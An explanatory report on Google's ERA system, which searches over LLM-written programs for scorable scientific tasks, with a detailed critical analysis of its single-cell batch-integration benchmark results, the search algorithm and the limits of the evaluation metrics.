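# ERA's benchmark results in biology, neuroscience, satellite imagery, time series and numerical analysis

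## What is ERA, and how does it search for a better program?

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that writes scientific software by trial and error. A person supplies a problem, some data and a way to grade answers. A large language model writes a program, a computer runs and grades it, and the model rewrites it. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times, with a search procedure choosing which earlier program the model should work from next. The result is ordinary Python code that a scientist can read, run and change without the language model.

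Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) first described ERA in a September 2025 preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. The paper has 42 authors, most of them at Google Research and Google DeepMind, with further affiliations at Harvard, MIT, Caltech and McGill. *Nature* published the final version on 19 May 2026, with a supplement containing the data splits, the prompts and the score of every program in some of the searches. On the same day, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google was gradually opening a tool called Computational Discovery to outside testers. Google built the tool from ERA and AlphaEvolve, another of its code-writing systems.

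### Scorable tasks

Much scientific software is written to get the best possible score on some numerical measure. A weather model, for example, contains formulas for what happens inside a column of air, and modellers adjust them until the forecasts match the observations. Aygün and colleagues call such software *empirical software*. They credit it with enabling several Nobel Prizes in Chemistry, including the 2024 prize for protein structure prediction. A *scorable task* is a problem for which a computer can automatically grade any candidate program.

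The ERA paper says that people write such software slowly and seldom try alternatives systematically, so they make many design choices by intuition or convenience. With automatic grading, no person has to look at each attempt, so a search can produce hundreds of bad programs on the way to a good one, and this takes only computing time.

Someone has to design the score that ERA tries to improve. Other researchers had already done this for most of the benchmarks below. But Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that designing a score for an open scientific question takes expertise and creativity, and that the user may have to revise it several times before the search produces anything useful.

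Researchers developed ERA on Kaggle competitions, public contests in which many people submit predictions for the same data, and then tested it on six tasks.

| Field | Task and data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Combine single-cell RNA measurements from different batches; six public datasets, about 1.7 million cells | Mean of 13 metrics (higher is better) |
| Public health | Forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories | Weighted interval score (lower is better) |
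| Satellite and aerial imagery | Assign every pixel to one of 17 land-cover classes; 2,100 images | Mean overlap of predicted and true regions (higher is better) |
| Neuroscience | Predict the activity of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish; 7,879 time steps | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
| Time series | Forecast 97 datasets from seven domains | Error relative to a simple seasonal forecast (lower is better) |
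| Numerical analysis | Compute 38 integrals that a standard routine gets wrong | Logarithm of the fractional error |

In a retrospective test on the COVID-19 task over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates.

### Training, validation and held-out data

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They use *training data* to fit a program's parameters, *validation data* to choose between candidate programs, and *held-out data* to compute the final score. The held-out data are not used during the search.

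Data is held back because picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score on the data used to pick it. Suppose 500 programs all have a true score of 0.70, and chance variation in the validation set shifts each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The highest of the 500 scores will be, on average, about three standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 0.73 on the validation set, although it is no better than the other 499, and will fall back to about 0.70 on fresh data.

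Programs in a real search are closely related and are scored on the same validation data, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. That makes the inflation smaller than in the example. But a program that happens to fit some quirk of the validation data gets a high score, so the model rewrites it more often and its descendants inherit the quirk, which adds to the inflation. The size of the net effect is hard to predict, which is why a final score on untouched data matters so much.

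For the single-cell task, Aygün and colleagues carefully separated the data used in the search from the data used for the final score. They drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from a single dataset, using one to grade every program during a search and the other to choose between three repeat searches. The final score came from six different datasets. (They call the first sample "training" data, although it served as validation data because they used it to pick the winner within each search.) The zebrafish benchmark assigns 70% of each recording condition to training, 10% to validation and 20% to the final test, and the validation portion guided the search. The time-series benchmark also has its own validation and test portions. They split the integrals at random, with 19 for the search and 19 for the test.

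The satellite task looks weaker because its description mentions an 80/20 split and a final score on the 420 test images, but no third portion for guiding the search. The programs may have set aside some of their training images for that purpose. If the search instead used scores on the test images, the reported results are somewhat inflated, for the reason just described. It is unclear from the published account which happened.

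Held-out data can also lose some of their value. If researchers score ten finished programs on them and report the best as their main result, they are again selecting by measured score, which tends to inflate that score. The effect is smaller here, about one and a half standard deviations for ten equally good and independent programs.

### One cycle of the search

Each cycle starts with a prompt. For the single-cell task, it contains a description of the problem, code for reading the data, code for the metrics and, optionally, a paragraph or two suggesting a method. It also contains the *parent*, an earlier program for the model to improve, and information on how that program performed. The model must write one function with fixed inputs and outputs, so that the same grading code can run any candidate.

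The language model returns new code. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025 that is now old, so the results probably understate what the same procedure would achieve with a current model. ERA runs the code in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment where a faulty program can do no damage, and then computes the score. A run takes from about a minute for the integrals to more than three hours for the zebrafish task.

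Many programs fail. In the satellite search that Aygün and colleagues publish in full, five of the first ten programs scored minus infinity, which presumably means the code crashed or returned nothing usable.

ERA adds each new program to the *tree* as a *node*, whatever its score, and links it to the parent it came from. The search never deletes a node. After a set number of cycles, it returns the program with the highest score. The limit was 300 nodes for each dataset in one version of the time-series experiment, 500 for single-cell data, and about 1,000 for the integrals.

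In the reference code in Google Research's *ERA* repository, the user writes two functions. One takes the problem and a past solution and obtains a new solution, normally by prompting a language model. The other runs a solution and scores it. The search uses only the scores and the links between programs, so it doesn't depend on the subject matter.

The published algorithm handles one program at a time, but the actual runs must have overlapped. Five hundred single-cell programs at an average of eight minutes each would take nearly three days in sequence, while Aygün and colleagues report about seven hours per search.

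### Choosing which program to rewrite

Everything so far would also work with a simple rule, such as always rewriting the best program found. But the best program may have no room left to improve, while a slightly worse one has plenty. Spreading rewrites evenly across all programs avoids getting stuck on one but uses most of the attempts on bad programs.

ERA's compromise comes from a family of methods known as *upper confidence bound* rules, which add to each option's estimated value a bonus for having had few tries. For every program u in the tree, the search computes

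RankScore(u) + c · (1/|T|) · √N_total / (1 + V(u))

and the model rewrites the program with the highest result. The symbols mean the following.

- T is the tree, and |T| is the number of programs in it.
- RankScore(u) is (Rank(u) − 1) / (|T| − 1), where the worst program in the tree has rank 1 and the best has rank |T|. The worst program therefore gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest sit at even distances in between. (With only the root in the tree there is nothing to choose between, and the value makes no difference.)
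- V(u) is the visit count. It starts at 1 when a program enters the tree, and it goes up by 1 each time a new program appears anywhere below it, whether as a child, a grandchild or something more distant. V(u) is thus the size of the branch that begins at u, counting u itself.
- N_total is the sum of V(u) over all programs in the tree.
- 1/|T| is a *flat prior*: every program gets the same weight in advance. AlphaZero, the DeepMind game-playing program that inspired the rule, has at this point a neural network's guess at how promising each move is.
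- c is the exploration constant, which sets how much the bonus counts. Aygün and colleagues use 1.

For example, a tree might hold four programs: a root with a score of 0.50 and its three children, A (0.80), B (0.78) and C (0.60). Their rank scores are 0 for the root, 1/3 for C, 2/3 for B and 1 for A. The root has a visit count of 4 and the others have 1 each, so N_total is 7. A's value is 1 + ¼ · √7 / 2, or about 1.33. B's is about 1.00, and the values for C and the root are lower, so the model rewrites A.

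Now suppose A's new child scores below all the others, and this keeps happening. Each failure adds a program to the tree and one visit each to A and the root.

| Programs in the tree | Poor children of A | N_total | Value of A | Value of B | Rewritten next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 1.331 | 0.997 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 1.211 | 1.066 | A |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 1.150 | 1.100 | A |
| 7 | 3 | 16 | 1.114 | 1.119 | B |

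After A produces three poor children, the search no longer picks it next, although A is still the best program in the tree. One reason is that A's bonus shrinks with every visit, from 0.33 to 0.11, while B's falls only slightly. The other is that each poor child ranks at the bottom, which raises B's rank score from 0.67 to 0.83 because B now beats five programs out of six.

If B's child also scores poorly, the search returns to A, whose value in the next round is 1.11 against 1.04 for B. If B's child scores 0.82 instead, it ranks first with a fresh bonus, and the search continues from that child.

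ERA can use the same value of c for every task because it uses ranks instead of raw scores. Finite scores lie between 0 and about 0.8 in the satellite search, and run from below −80 to about −0.85 in the integral search. Both searches also contain programs that score minus infinity, which would make any average of raw scores meaningless. However, ranks discard the size of an improvement, so a program that barely beats the previous best and one that beats it tenfold both move up one place.

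The formula also favors high-ranked programs more strongly as the tree grows. N_total is the sum of all programs' generations, counting the root as generation one. In a tree of 500 programs with an average generation of 20, N_total is 10,000, and a program the search has not yet rewritten gets a bonus of (1/500) · 100 / 2, or 0.1. This is the largest bonus any program in that tree can have. Since the best program always has a value above 1, a program with a rank score below 0.9 cannot be selected. The search therefore chooses from roughly the top fifty programs, and the other 450 can be selected only if their ranks change.

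Aygün and colleagues find that scores level off after somewhere between 300 and 1,000 nodes. The satellite search in the supplement fits this pattern well. Its best score reached 0.756 by node 49 and 0.801 by node 187, but some 800 more programs raised it only to 0.815. Progress on the integrals was much less smooth. The best score rose only from −2.10 to −2.07 between nodes 361 and 686, then jumped to −0.88 at node 687. A flat stretch of 300 programs is weak evidence that a search has finished, at least on a task where one change of method can solve several test cases at once.

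### How this differs from other searches

Tree search is best known for its use in board games, but ERA's version differs in several ways. Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the possible rewrites of a piece of code have no complete list, because the language model can always produce another one, and the same prompt gives a different answer each time. AlphaZero starts from the root at every step and follows one branch at each fork until it reaches a position it has not yet expanded. ERA compares all programs in the tree directly and can rewrite any of them at any time, however many children they already have, which is why Google Research calls the algorithm *Flat UCB Tree Search*.

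Grading is also simpler in ERA than in game-playing programs, because each node is a complete program and running it gives the score. Traditional game programs judge a position by *rollouts*, in which they play the game to the end many times with random moves. AlphaZero replaced these with a neural network's estimate.

Because of this flat design, ERA values a program by its own score alone, and every descendant, good or bad, raises the program's visit count and so lowers its bonus. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares several selection rules for code-writing systems, including one that values each program by the best score among its descendants. Under that rule, a mediocre program with one excellent grandchild remains attractive. In ERA, the grandchild is itself a candidate and goes to the top of the ranking, but the search can't detect that a certain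 ancestor tends to produce good programs and should be given more children. The same paper describes TTT-Discover, which also uses ranks but puts them in the prior, where ERA has the flat 1/|T|.

*Beam search*, a common alternative, keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step, say ten, and permanently discards the rest. In the worked example, a beam of one would have dropped B at the start and could not have returned to it when A stalled. ERA keeps candidates that beam search would discard, which requires only more storage.

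*Genetic programming* is the oldest related method. It maintains a population of programs, grades each with a fitness function and breeds the better ones, traditionally by changing code at random or swapping fragments between two parent programs. Most random edits break the code. Aygün and colleagues see the main advance as replacing random edits with a language model, which can make a purposeful change, such as "add a seasonal term", and adjust the rest of the program to match. ERA shares this use of a language model with FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system in which the model proposed code for mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator kept what passed. Aygün and colleagues say ERA differs from FunSearch in its tree search and its use of knowledge from the literature.

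Experiments are needed to determine how much the tree adds over asking the model for many separate programs and keeping the best (*best-of-N*).

### Where the research ideas come from

Without guidance, a language model tends to start with a standard approach and refine it. Aygün and colleagues therefore add *research ideas* to the prompt. Each idea describes a method that the code should follow, and the search then works on versions of that method.

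The most productive source, by their account, was the existing literature. For the single-cell task they chose nine published methods, gave the PDF of each paper to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, and asked for a very short description and a list of steps that did not name the algorithm. Presumably this was to keep the code-writing model from calling an existing software package instead of building the method itself. The summary for one method, BBKNN, has a short paragraph and four steps: for each cell, go through every batch, find the nearest neighbours within that batch, merge the lists into one neighbourhood, and repeat for all cells. A full tree search then started from that text.

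Experts read the winning code from 30 single-cell searches whose prompts described a method, and judged that 28 of the programs followed the description. One of the two exceptions came from a search with instructions for a method called LIGER, but the program actually used a different method, ComBat. Such drift is to be expected, because the score measures only performance, not faithfulness to the description. ERA's programs are labeled by the idea in the prompt, so readers have to look at the code to know what a program does.

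Two other Google tools supplied ideas that didn't come from a specific paper. Gemini Deep Research searches the web and writes reports, and AI co-scientist generates research hypotheses. Aygün and colleagues print the request they gave Deep Research for the single-cell task. In it, they explain the problem, list the metrics, warn about memory limits and ask for ten "highly novel and creative ideas" and a "SUPERHUMAN METHOD". People then reviewed the proposals and removed one, and Gemini put the rest into the same format as the paper summaries. ERA ran a separate search for each of the remaining 21 ideas, nine from Deep Research and twelve from AI co-scientist.

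*Recombination* combines programs that ERA found in earlier searches. The researchers took the best program from each of 11 single-cell searches (the nine published methods, one further method without public code, and one run without any advice) and formed all 55 possible pairs. For each pair, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate a description of the main principles on which the two programs differ. They put that description in a new prompt with an instruction to combine the best parts of both, then ran a new tree search. The model writes a new program based on a description of the two methods in words, which is much closer to how a person would merge them than splicing pieces of code together, as genetic programming does. The new search can then fix any parts that do not work together.

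Finally, the researchers put their own suggestions into the prompt. In one run of the time-series task, they advised the model to use a software library of public holidays. In one of the zebrafish experiments, they told it to build on Jaxley, a simulator of the electrical behaviour of neurons. For the integrals, they supplied the starting program, a plain call to the standard routine, and asked for improvements. This help was modest, but some of ERA's results owe part of their success to it.

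## Did ERA beat the best existing methods for combining single-cell data?

ERA beat the best existing methods on the score that specialists already used to compare them. Its best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method in the comparison, and 40 of ERA's 87 programs for this task beat ComBat. ERA's wins over the other published methods are harder to interpret because the benchmark gives a method zero for every measurement it can't complete, and some published methods couldn't complete most of them.

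### Single-cell data and batch effects

Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts these copies in each of thousands of cells and produces a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Cells with similar rows usually belong to the same cell type, so biologists use these tables to find out which types a tissue contains and how a disease changes them.

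The counts also depend on who prepared the cells and which machine and chemicals they used. A *batch* is a group of cells with a common origin, such as one donor or one laboratory's experiment, and *batch effects* are the unwanted differences between batches. Suppose two laboratories measure T cells and B cells, and one detects more RNA per cell. A simple analysis might then group the cells by laboratory instead of by cell type. *Batch integration* should make the T cells from both laboratories look alike while keeping them distinct from the B cells.

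These two aims conflict. Shuffling all the cells at random would mix the batches perfectly but erase the biological differences between cells. Leaving the data unchanged would preserve those differences, but also the batch effects. Nearly 300 tools exist for this job, and they balance the two aims in different ways.

### The OpenProblems benchmark

Open Problems' *Batch integration* is a public benchmark that compares such tools on the same data. Version 2.0.0, which ERA's developers used, has six datasets totaling 1,747,937 cells. Four are human: immune cells from 16 tissues, kidneys with and without diabetic disease, and two collections covering many organs. The other two come from the mouse pancreas and hypothalamus.

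An integration method can return its result in three forms:

- a corrected gene table
- an *embedding*, which gives each cell a position in a space of perhaps 50 or 100 dimensions instead of thousands of genes
- a *neighbour graph*, which links each cell to the cells most similar to it.

A computer can derive an embedding from a gene table and a graph from an embedding, but it can't reverse either step. This matters because some of the 13 metrics need more than a graph.

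| Metric | What a high score means | Minimum output needed |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Clusters of cells match the cell-type labels | Graph |
| NMI | The same, measured with a different formula | Graph |
| Isolated label F1 | A cell type found in few batches forms its own cluster | Graph |
| Graph connectivity | Cells of one type form a connected network | Graph |
| cLISI | A cell's neighbours are mostly of one type | Graph |
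| iLISI | A cell's neighbours come from many batches | Graph |
| ASW label | Different cell types lie far apart | Embedding |
| Isolated label ASW | A cell type found in few batches lies apart from the rest | Embedding |
| ASW batch | Batches overlap within each cell type | Embedding |
| kBET | Small neighbourhoods have the expected mix of batches | Embedding |
| PCR | The batch explains less of the variation than before | Embedding |
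| Cell-cycle conservation | Differences due to cell division survive | Embedding |
| HVG overlap | The genes that varied most before still do so afterwards | Gene table |

A method can therefore earn points on all 13 metrics if it returns a gene table, on 12 if it returns an embedding, and on six if it returns only a graph.

### How the benchmark computes a score

The metrics have different natural ranges, so the benchmark also runs seven *control methods* that are very good or very bad on purpose. One places each cell according to its cell-type label, which an ordinary method does not know. Others shuffle the cells or leave the data unchanged. For each metric on each dataset, the scaled score is

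(raw value − lowest control) / (highest control − lowest control)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. If the controls range from 0.20 to 0.80, a raw value of 0.65 becomes 0.75.

The limits at 0 and 1 sometimes hide large differences. In one case, the published method BBKNN had a scaled iLISI score of 35, which counts as 1. Another method, Scanorama, had −1.5 on HVG overlap, which counts as 0.

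The overall score is the plain average of 78 measurements, 13 metrics on each of six datasets. A measurement that fails, for instance because the program ran out of memory, counts as 0. A program that averages 0.70 on the 57 measurements it completes therefore scores 0.51 (0.70 × 57 / 78), the same as a program that completes all 78 with an average of 0.51.

### How the experiment worked

Aygün and colleagues took the data that guided the searches from CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell data. They looked for healthy human datasets with at least 2,000 cells, ten cell types, seven donors and two of the sequencing techniques used in the benchmark. Of the 22 datasets that qualified, they picked one by hand and drew the two samples of 20,000 cells from it.

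Each method had three searches (*replicates*) of 500 programs. Of the three winning programs, the one that did best on the second sample was tested on the six benchmark datasets. This test is demanding because those datasets include another species, a disease and many other tissues.

On 11 July 2025, the benchmark listed 19 methods. Three appeared twice, once in the programming language R and once in Python, so 16 were distinct. Aygün and colleagues left out seven of the 16.

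Six of the omitted methods were *foundation models*, large neural networks already trained on huge collections of cells: UCE, SCimilarity, Geneformer, scPRINT and two versions of scGPT. The reasons given for omitting them are that they perform very poorly on the benchmark and use much more training data. Only UCE scored better than the control that leaves the data unchanged. But some of the poor scores come from failed runs. According to Open Problems, scPRINT and one version of scGPT have no results, and Geneformer, SCimilarity and the other scGPT each lack 41% of theirs. The scores are therefore weak evidence about foundation models in general. Leaving these six out did not make ERA look better, though, because they all ranked below ComBat.

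The seventh was scANVI, which learns from cell-type labels. Aygün and colleagues treat it as a control because many of the metrics use the same labels. That is reasonable, but it means a program "above the leaderboard" scores higher than every published method except possibly scANVI.

Nine methods remained: ComBat, BBKNN, Harmony, LIGER, Scanorama, SCALEX, scVI, and two variants of a technique called mutual nearest neighbours (mnnCorrect and fastMNN).

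### ERA's versions against the published ones

ERA's version scored higher overall than the published one for eight of the nine methods. The benchmark's quality checks show that some of the published versions were easy to beat.

| Published method | Missing measurements (of 78) | Highest possible overall score |
|---|---|---|
| mnnCorrect | 67 | 0.14 |
| BBKNN | 43 | 0.45 |
| Harmony, LIGER, fastMNN, scVI | 10 each | 0.87 |
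| ComBat, Scanorama, SCALEX | 7 or fewer | 0.91 or more |

A method had to do little more than finish the run to beat mnnCorrect. BBKNN returns only a neighbour graph, so it loses all 42 measurements on seven of the 13 metrics, and it loses one more for some other reason. Version 1.0.0 of Open Problems instead graded graphs in a separate sub-task with four metrics of its own. Aygün and colleagues also compare each published method with its ERA versions on only the measurements that all of them completed. This comparison is fairer, but the count of eight out of nine comes from the overall score.

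The comparison with ComBat is more informative because missing results can't explain much of the 14% gap. ComBat returns a corrected gene table and completed at least 71 of its 78 measurements. The benchmark's maintainers produced the published scores in a January 2025 run, while Aygün and colleagues ran ERA's programs themselves. Memory and time limits may have differed between the runs, which leaves a small uncertainty.

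ERA also beat ComBat when the prompt contained no research idea. The resulting program takes a similar approach to ComBat but scores higher than any published method in the comparison. A language model with a score to improve could therefore match the state of the art by refining ComBat, a method from 2007, which suggests that newer methods had gained little on this benchmark.

### The 40 programs that beat the leaderboard

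Counting every source of ideas, ERA produced 87 programs for this task.

| Source of the idea | Programs | Above all published methods | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine published methods, TabVI, and no advice | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Recombinations of those 11 | 55 | 29 | 53% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Total | 87 | 40 | 46% |

(TabVI is a neural-network method whose developers had not released their code.)

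Most of the 40 came from recombination, mainly because there were so many recombinations. A recombined program was no more likely to beat the leaderboard than one of the 11 programs that were recombined. The Deep Research ideas included diffusion models, graph neural networks and contrastive learning, and four of the nine beat ComBat. The ideas from AI co-scientist did much worse, though with only 12 of them it's hard to say how general this is.

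The 40 programs are not independent discoveries, because each base method went into ten recombinations and a good component could turn up in many programs. Aygün and colleagues tried to measure the variety by using a Gemini model to convert each program into a list of 3,072 numbers and then comparing the lists. All pairs of the 40 programs had a similarity above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical, while comparisons with programs for the unrelated time-series task averaged 0.74. The programs fell into two main clusters, one that used deep learning and one that did not. These results show some variety, but not how many distinct ideas the programs contain.

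Aygün and colleagues also compared each of the 55 recombinations with the two programs it came from. They averaged only the measurements that all three programs had completed, so failures could not decide the result.

| Result of the recombination | Number | If the three programs were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Better than both parents | 24 | about 18 |
| Better than one parent | 22 | about 18 |
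| Better than neither | 9 | about 18 |

The last column shows what chance alone would give if each new program and its two parents were equally good, so that each had a one-in-three chance of being best. Recombination clearly helped to avoid bad results, since only nine programs scored below both parents. It had a smaller advantage in producing programs that beat both parents, with 24 against an expected 18. The 55 results also aren't independent, because they share 11 parents, and a win counts however narrow it is. Recombination looks useful, but these results don't show that merging two methods usually gives something better than either.

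### Inside the winning program

The best program came from a tree search that started with a description of BBKNN (*batch balanced k-nearest neighbours*). Aygün and colleagues call the program BBKNN (TS), for tree search. It combines BBKNN with ComBat, although nobody had asked for a combination.

*ComBat* works on one gene at a time. For each batch it estimates how far the gene's average lies from the overall average (the shift) and how strongly the gene varies compared with other batches (the scale). In simplified form,

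corrected value = overall mean + (value − overall mean − shift) / scale.

If a gene has an overall mean of 5, and its values in one batch are 2 too high but vary by a normal amount, ComBat changes a value of 8 in that batch to 6. Estimates for a single gene are noisy, so ComBat pulls them towards the average for all genes in the batch. It applies the same correction to every cell in a batch, so it can't repair a batch effect that distorts only one cell type.

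*BBKNN* does not change the gene table, so batch effects remain in the data. Because of them, an ordinary search for a cell's nearest neighbours finds mostly cells from its own batch. BBKNN instead searches each batch separately.

ERA's program runs both methods in sequence:

1. It rescales the counts so that every cell has the same total, takes logarithms, and standardises each gene to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
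2. It applies ComBat to the resulting table.
3. It reduces the table to 100 dimensions with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the cells differ most. This is the embedding it returns.
4. For each cell, it finds the ten nearest cells in every batch, measured in that embedding. (In the cell's own batch it finds only nine, because the cell itself takes up one place.)
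5. It merges these lists, keeps the 50 closest cells, and links the cell to each of them. All links have equal weight.

Published BBKNN also computes its neighbours from a PCA embedding, but without the ComBat correction. ComBat removes the overall difference between batches, and the neighbour search then handles the remaining differences locally. The ComBat correction first appeared in program 429 of 500, so a search limited to 400 programs would not have found it.

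Step 5 also weakens the "balanced" part of BBKNN. With eight batches, a cell has 79 candidates and keeps the closest 50, so some batches may drop out entirely. The mouse pancreas data come from 56 samples. If each sample counts as a batch, a cell could have more than 500 candidates, and the 50 it keeps might come from only a handful of batches. The limit, which is not in the prompt's description, presumably saves memory and may also improve the score by dropping links between dissimilar cells.

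### Which part of the program earns the points

BBKNN (TS) returns an embedding and a graph, and different metrics apply to each. According to comments the language model wrote in the code, metrics "like ASW, LISI, PCR" evaluate the embedding, and the metrics also use the graph. The comments are not quite right about LISI, which Open Problems computes on graphs.

By the benchmark's definitions, the neighbour search in steps 4 and 5 can affect only the six graph metrics, which account for 36 of the 78 measurements. On the six embedding metrics, the program is ComBat followed by PCA. Published ComBat treats the embedding in nearly the same way, so much of the program's lead over it should come from the graph metrics. The program also returns a corrected gene table, but the code does not show whether the grader used this for HVG overlap.

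This also affects the comparison with published BBKNN. Aygün and colleagues report that BBKNN (TS) equalled or beat it on every dataset and on 11 of 13 metrics. Published BBKNN has no results for seven of those metrics, and no program can score below zero, so BBKNN (TS) could not lose on them. Its two losses must be among the six metrics that grade graphs. Where both methods had real scores, then, ERA's version equalled or beat the original on four of six metrics, which is still a good result but a less one-sided one. According to the package's documentation, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, the graph is the original's primary output of interest.

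To find out which steps mattered, Aygün and colleagues ran an *ablation*, removing parts of the program and scoring what remained on the benchmark datasets. They tested combinations of the standardisation, ComBat with PCA, and the neighbour search, with three runs of each. For the neighbour search, they tried both ERA's code and the existing BBKNN package. The ComBat-corrected embedding was critical for improving both versions. The useful discovery is therefore the combination of methods more than ERA's code for it, and a biologist could try it by running two existing tools one after the other.

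The ablation includes only the overall score, so it doesn't show how much ComBat helped by giving the neighbour search better data and how much by improving the embedding itself.

In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, Referee 9 accepts that ERA improved the metric as directed, but points out that the best method merges an existing method with the previous leader. The referee calls the gains minimal for most of the programs that beat the old best and modest for the top one, and would have preferred a completely different approach that won by a wide margin. The referee fairly describes how new the method is, but finding the combination still had some value, because both components had been public for years and the benchmark's list did not include the pairing.

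### Could tuning explain the gain?

Most methods have settings, such as the number of neighbours or dimensions, and the benchmark runs may not have used the best values. If so, ERA might have won just by adjusting them. Aygün and colleagues checked this by tuning the published methods with Optuna, a program that tries out settings automatically. Experts chose which settings to vary and over what range. The researchers tuned the methods on the same 20,000 cells that guided ERA's searches, then ran them on the benchmark datasets.

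ERA still improved on the tuned methods. Aygün and colleagues ran the tuned methods themselves, which removes most of the worry that differences between computers affected the results. Tuned mnnCorrect ran out of memory on all six datasets, so ERA could not be compared with it.

Optuna made only five attempts per setting, so a method with six settings got 30 attempts, while ERA wrote 1,500 programs per method over its three searches. The Optuna comparison makes it unlikely that poor default settings explain ERA's lead, but it doesn't show what a much longer tuning run would have achieved, or whether best-of-N would have done as well as the tree search.

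### Did the programs follow their instructions?

Two of the 30 programs the experts read did not follow the method in their prompt. One was the LIGER program that switched to ComBat. The other came from a Scanorama search and called an existing package for mutual nearest neighbours.

The experts' notes also show that the searches often arrived at ComBat, which is unsurprising because it was already the best published method. Two of the three searches without advice used ComBat followed by a PCA-like step, as did the stray LIGER program. One of the three BBKNN searches added ComBat to the requested method, so comparing "ERA's BBKNN" with "ERA's ComBat" partly compares ComBat with itself.

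Only one of the three BBKNN searches found the winning combination. Another produced a program that corrected the data and returned a two-step embedding that supposedly reflected the neighbours. The third produced a program that grouped cells by spectral clustering and did not compute the link strengths. All three programs followed the description, so the description alone did not produce the 14% gain. Choosing the best of three on separate data is sound, but someone who ran a single search could easily have ended up with a worse program.

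### Programs that failed on the full datasets

Aygün and colleagues describe the scores as largely consistent between replicates, but the weakest replicates for three methods completed only part of the benchmark.

| Method | Measurements completed (of 78) | Highest possible overall score |
|---|---|---|
| BBKNN | 30 | 0.38 |
| TabVI | 45 | 0.58 |
| Scanorama | 57 | 0.73 |

The likely cause is the size of the data. During a search, every program ran on 20,000 cells, and the score did not penalise code that would run out of memory or time on more. For example, a program that stores the distance between every pair of cells, at eight bytes per distance, needs about 3 gigabytes for 20,000 cells but about 1.2 terabytes for the roughly 385,000 cells in the mouse hypothalamus collection.

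Choosing between replicates on the second sample could not screen out programs that fail at full size, because that sample was just as small. The chosen BBKNN program happens to work at full size. Running each finalist once on a large dataset before choosing would be a simple remedy. The prompts may already have helped a little. According to a comment in BBKNN (TS), its settings suit datasets of up to about 300,000 cells, so the model probably had some information about the size of the final task.

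### Has anyone else tested it?

Updates to the benchmark have done little to support or undermine ERA's result. In April 2026, the Open Problems' *Batch integration* page still showed 19 methods and 13 metrics, and none of ERA's programs. Mueller, Luecken and colleagues, in *Batch Integration*, have since published a release candidate for version 2.1.0, which was online in August 2026. It has the same six datasets but 24 methods and 17 metrics, including two new ones that test whether clusters of cells coincide with batches. BBKNN (TS) is not among the 24 methods, so the official leaderboard offers no independent score for it. Aygün and colleagues scored the "40 methods above the leaderboard" themselves, using the benchmark's data and formula.

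Failed runs can also affect the ranking in the new version. Mueller and colleagues have only 1,862 of the 3,162 results that a complete run would give, and their automatic checks flag 57 serious problems. The share of missing measurements has risen from at most 10% in version 2.0.0 to 86% for SCALEX, and from 14% to 87% for UCE. These increases don't necessarily mean that the methods got worse. Until the maintainers fix these problems, the new table is a poor basis for judging whether ERA's lead has lasted.

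One outside reaction is a blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), by a University of Virginia bioinformatician who has built similar tools. The post says the single-cell gains appear "real and meaningful" and the combined methods are fairly easy to understand. It also warns that a lead on a benchmark does not always carry over to other data, and calls independent replication critical. The bioinformatician based this assessment on the preprint and did not run the program.

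Testing BBKNN (TS) should be fairly easy, because the supplement contains its full code and the benchmark data are public. Repeating the search that produced the method is harder. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 6 objects that the released code is a generic tree search without the prompts, scoring programs and recombination tools used to produce the published results. Referee 7 considers the code sufficient for applying the algorithm to new problems, but would have liked complete instructions for at least one task in the paper.

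## Does a higher integration score mean better biology?

A higher score does not necessarily mean better biology. The metrics detect many bad integrations, but researchers have found methods that score well while merging distinct cells or distorting how cell types relate to each other. There is no direct evidence that ERA's best program does this, and its lead over ComBat seems to come mostly from the more reliable metrics. However, its reported scores all come from the benchmark's own metrics, so they can't rule this out.

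### What the metrics reward

The 13 metrics closely match those in Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, which compared 16 integration methods. Five of them (iLISI, kBET, PCR, ASW batch and graph connectivity) measure how well the batches mix. Six measure whether labelled cell types stay distinct, and the other two, cell-cycle conservation and HVG overlap, measure whether biological variation is preserved without using cell-type labels. The benchmark weights all 13 equally, so mixing makes up 5/13 (38%) of the overall score, compared with the 40% that Luecken and colleagues chose.

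Nine of the 13 metrics in the score use cell-type labels, including kBET, ASW batch and graph connectivity, which Luecken and colleagues compute within each labelled cell type. If the labels leave out a biological difference, only two metrics are designed to detect its loss.

In complex data, mixing batches often conflicts with preserving biological differences. One of the 2021 datasets has lung cells from the airways and from the tissue where gas is exchanged. Endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, function differently in the two locations. BBKNN merged the two groups of endothelial cells, while Scanorama kept them distinct.

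Luecken and colleagues found that BBKNN generally favours mixing batches over preserving biological variation. Standardising each gene before integration had a similar effect, improving batch removal in 79% of comparisons but worsening the conservation of biology in 72%. ERA's best program, BBKNN (TS), uses both methods, so it may remove biological variation along with batch effects.

### Two metrics in full

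ASW label and ASW batch both use the *silhouette*, a measure from 1987 of how clearly a point belongs to its own group. For each cell,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the cell's average distance to the other cells in its group, and b is its average distance to the cells in the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap.

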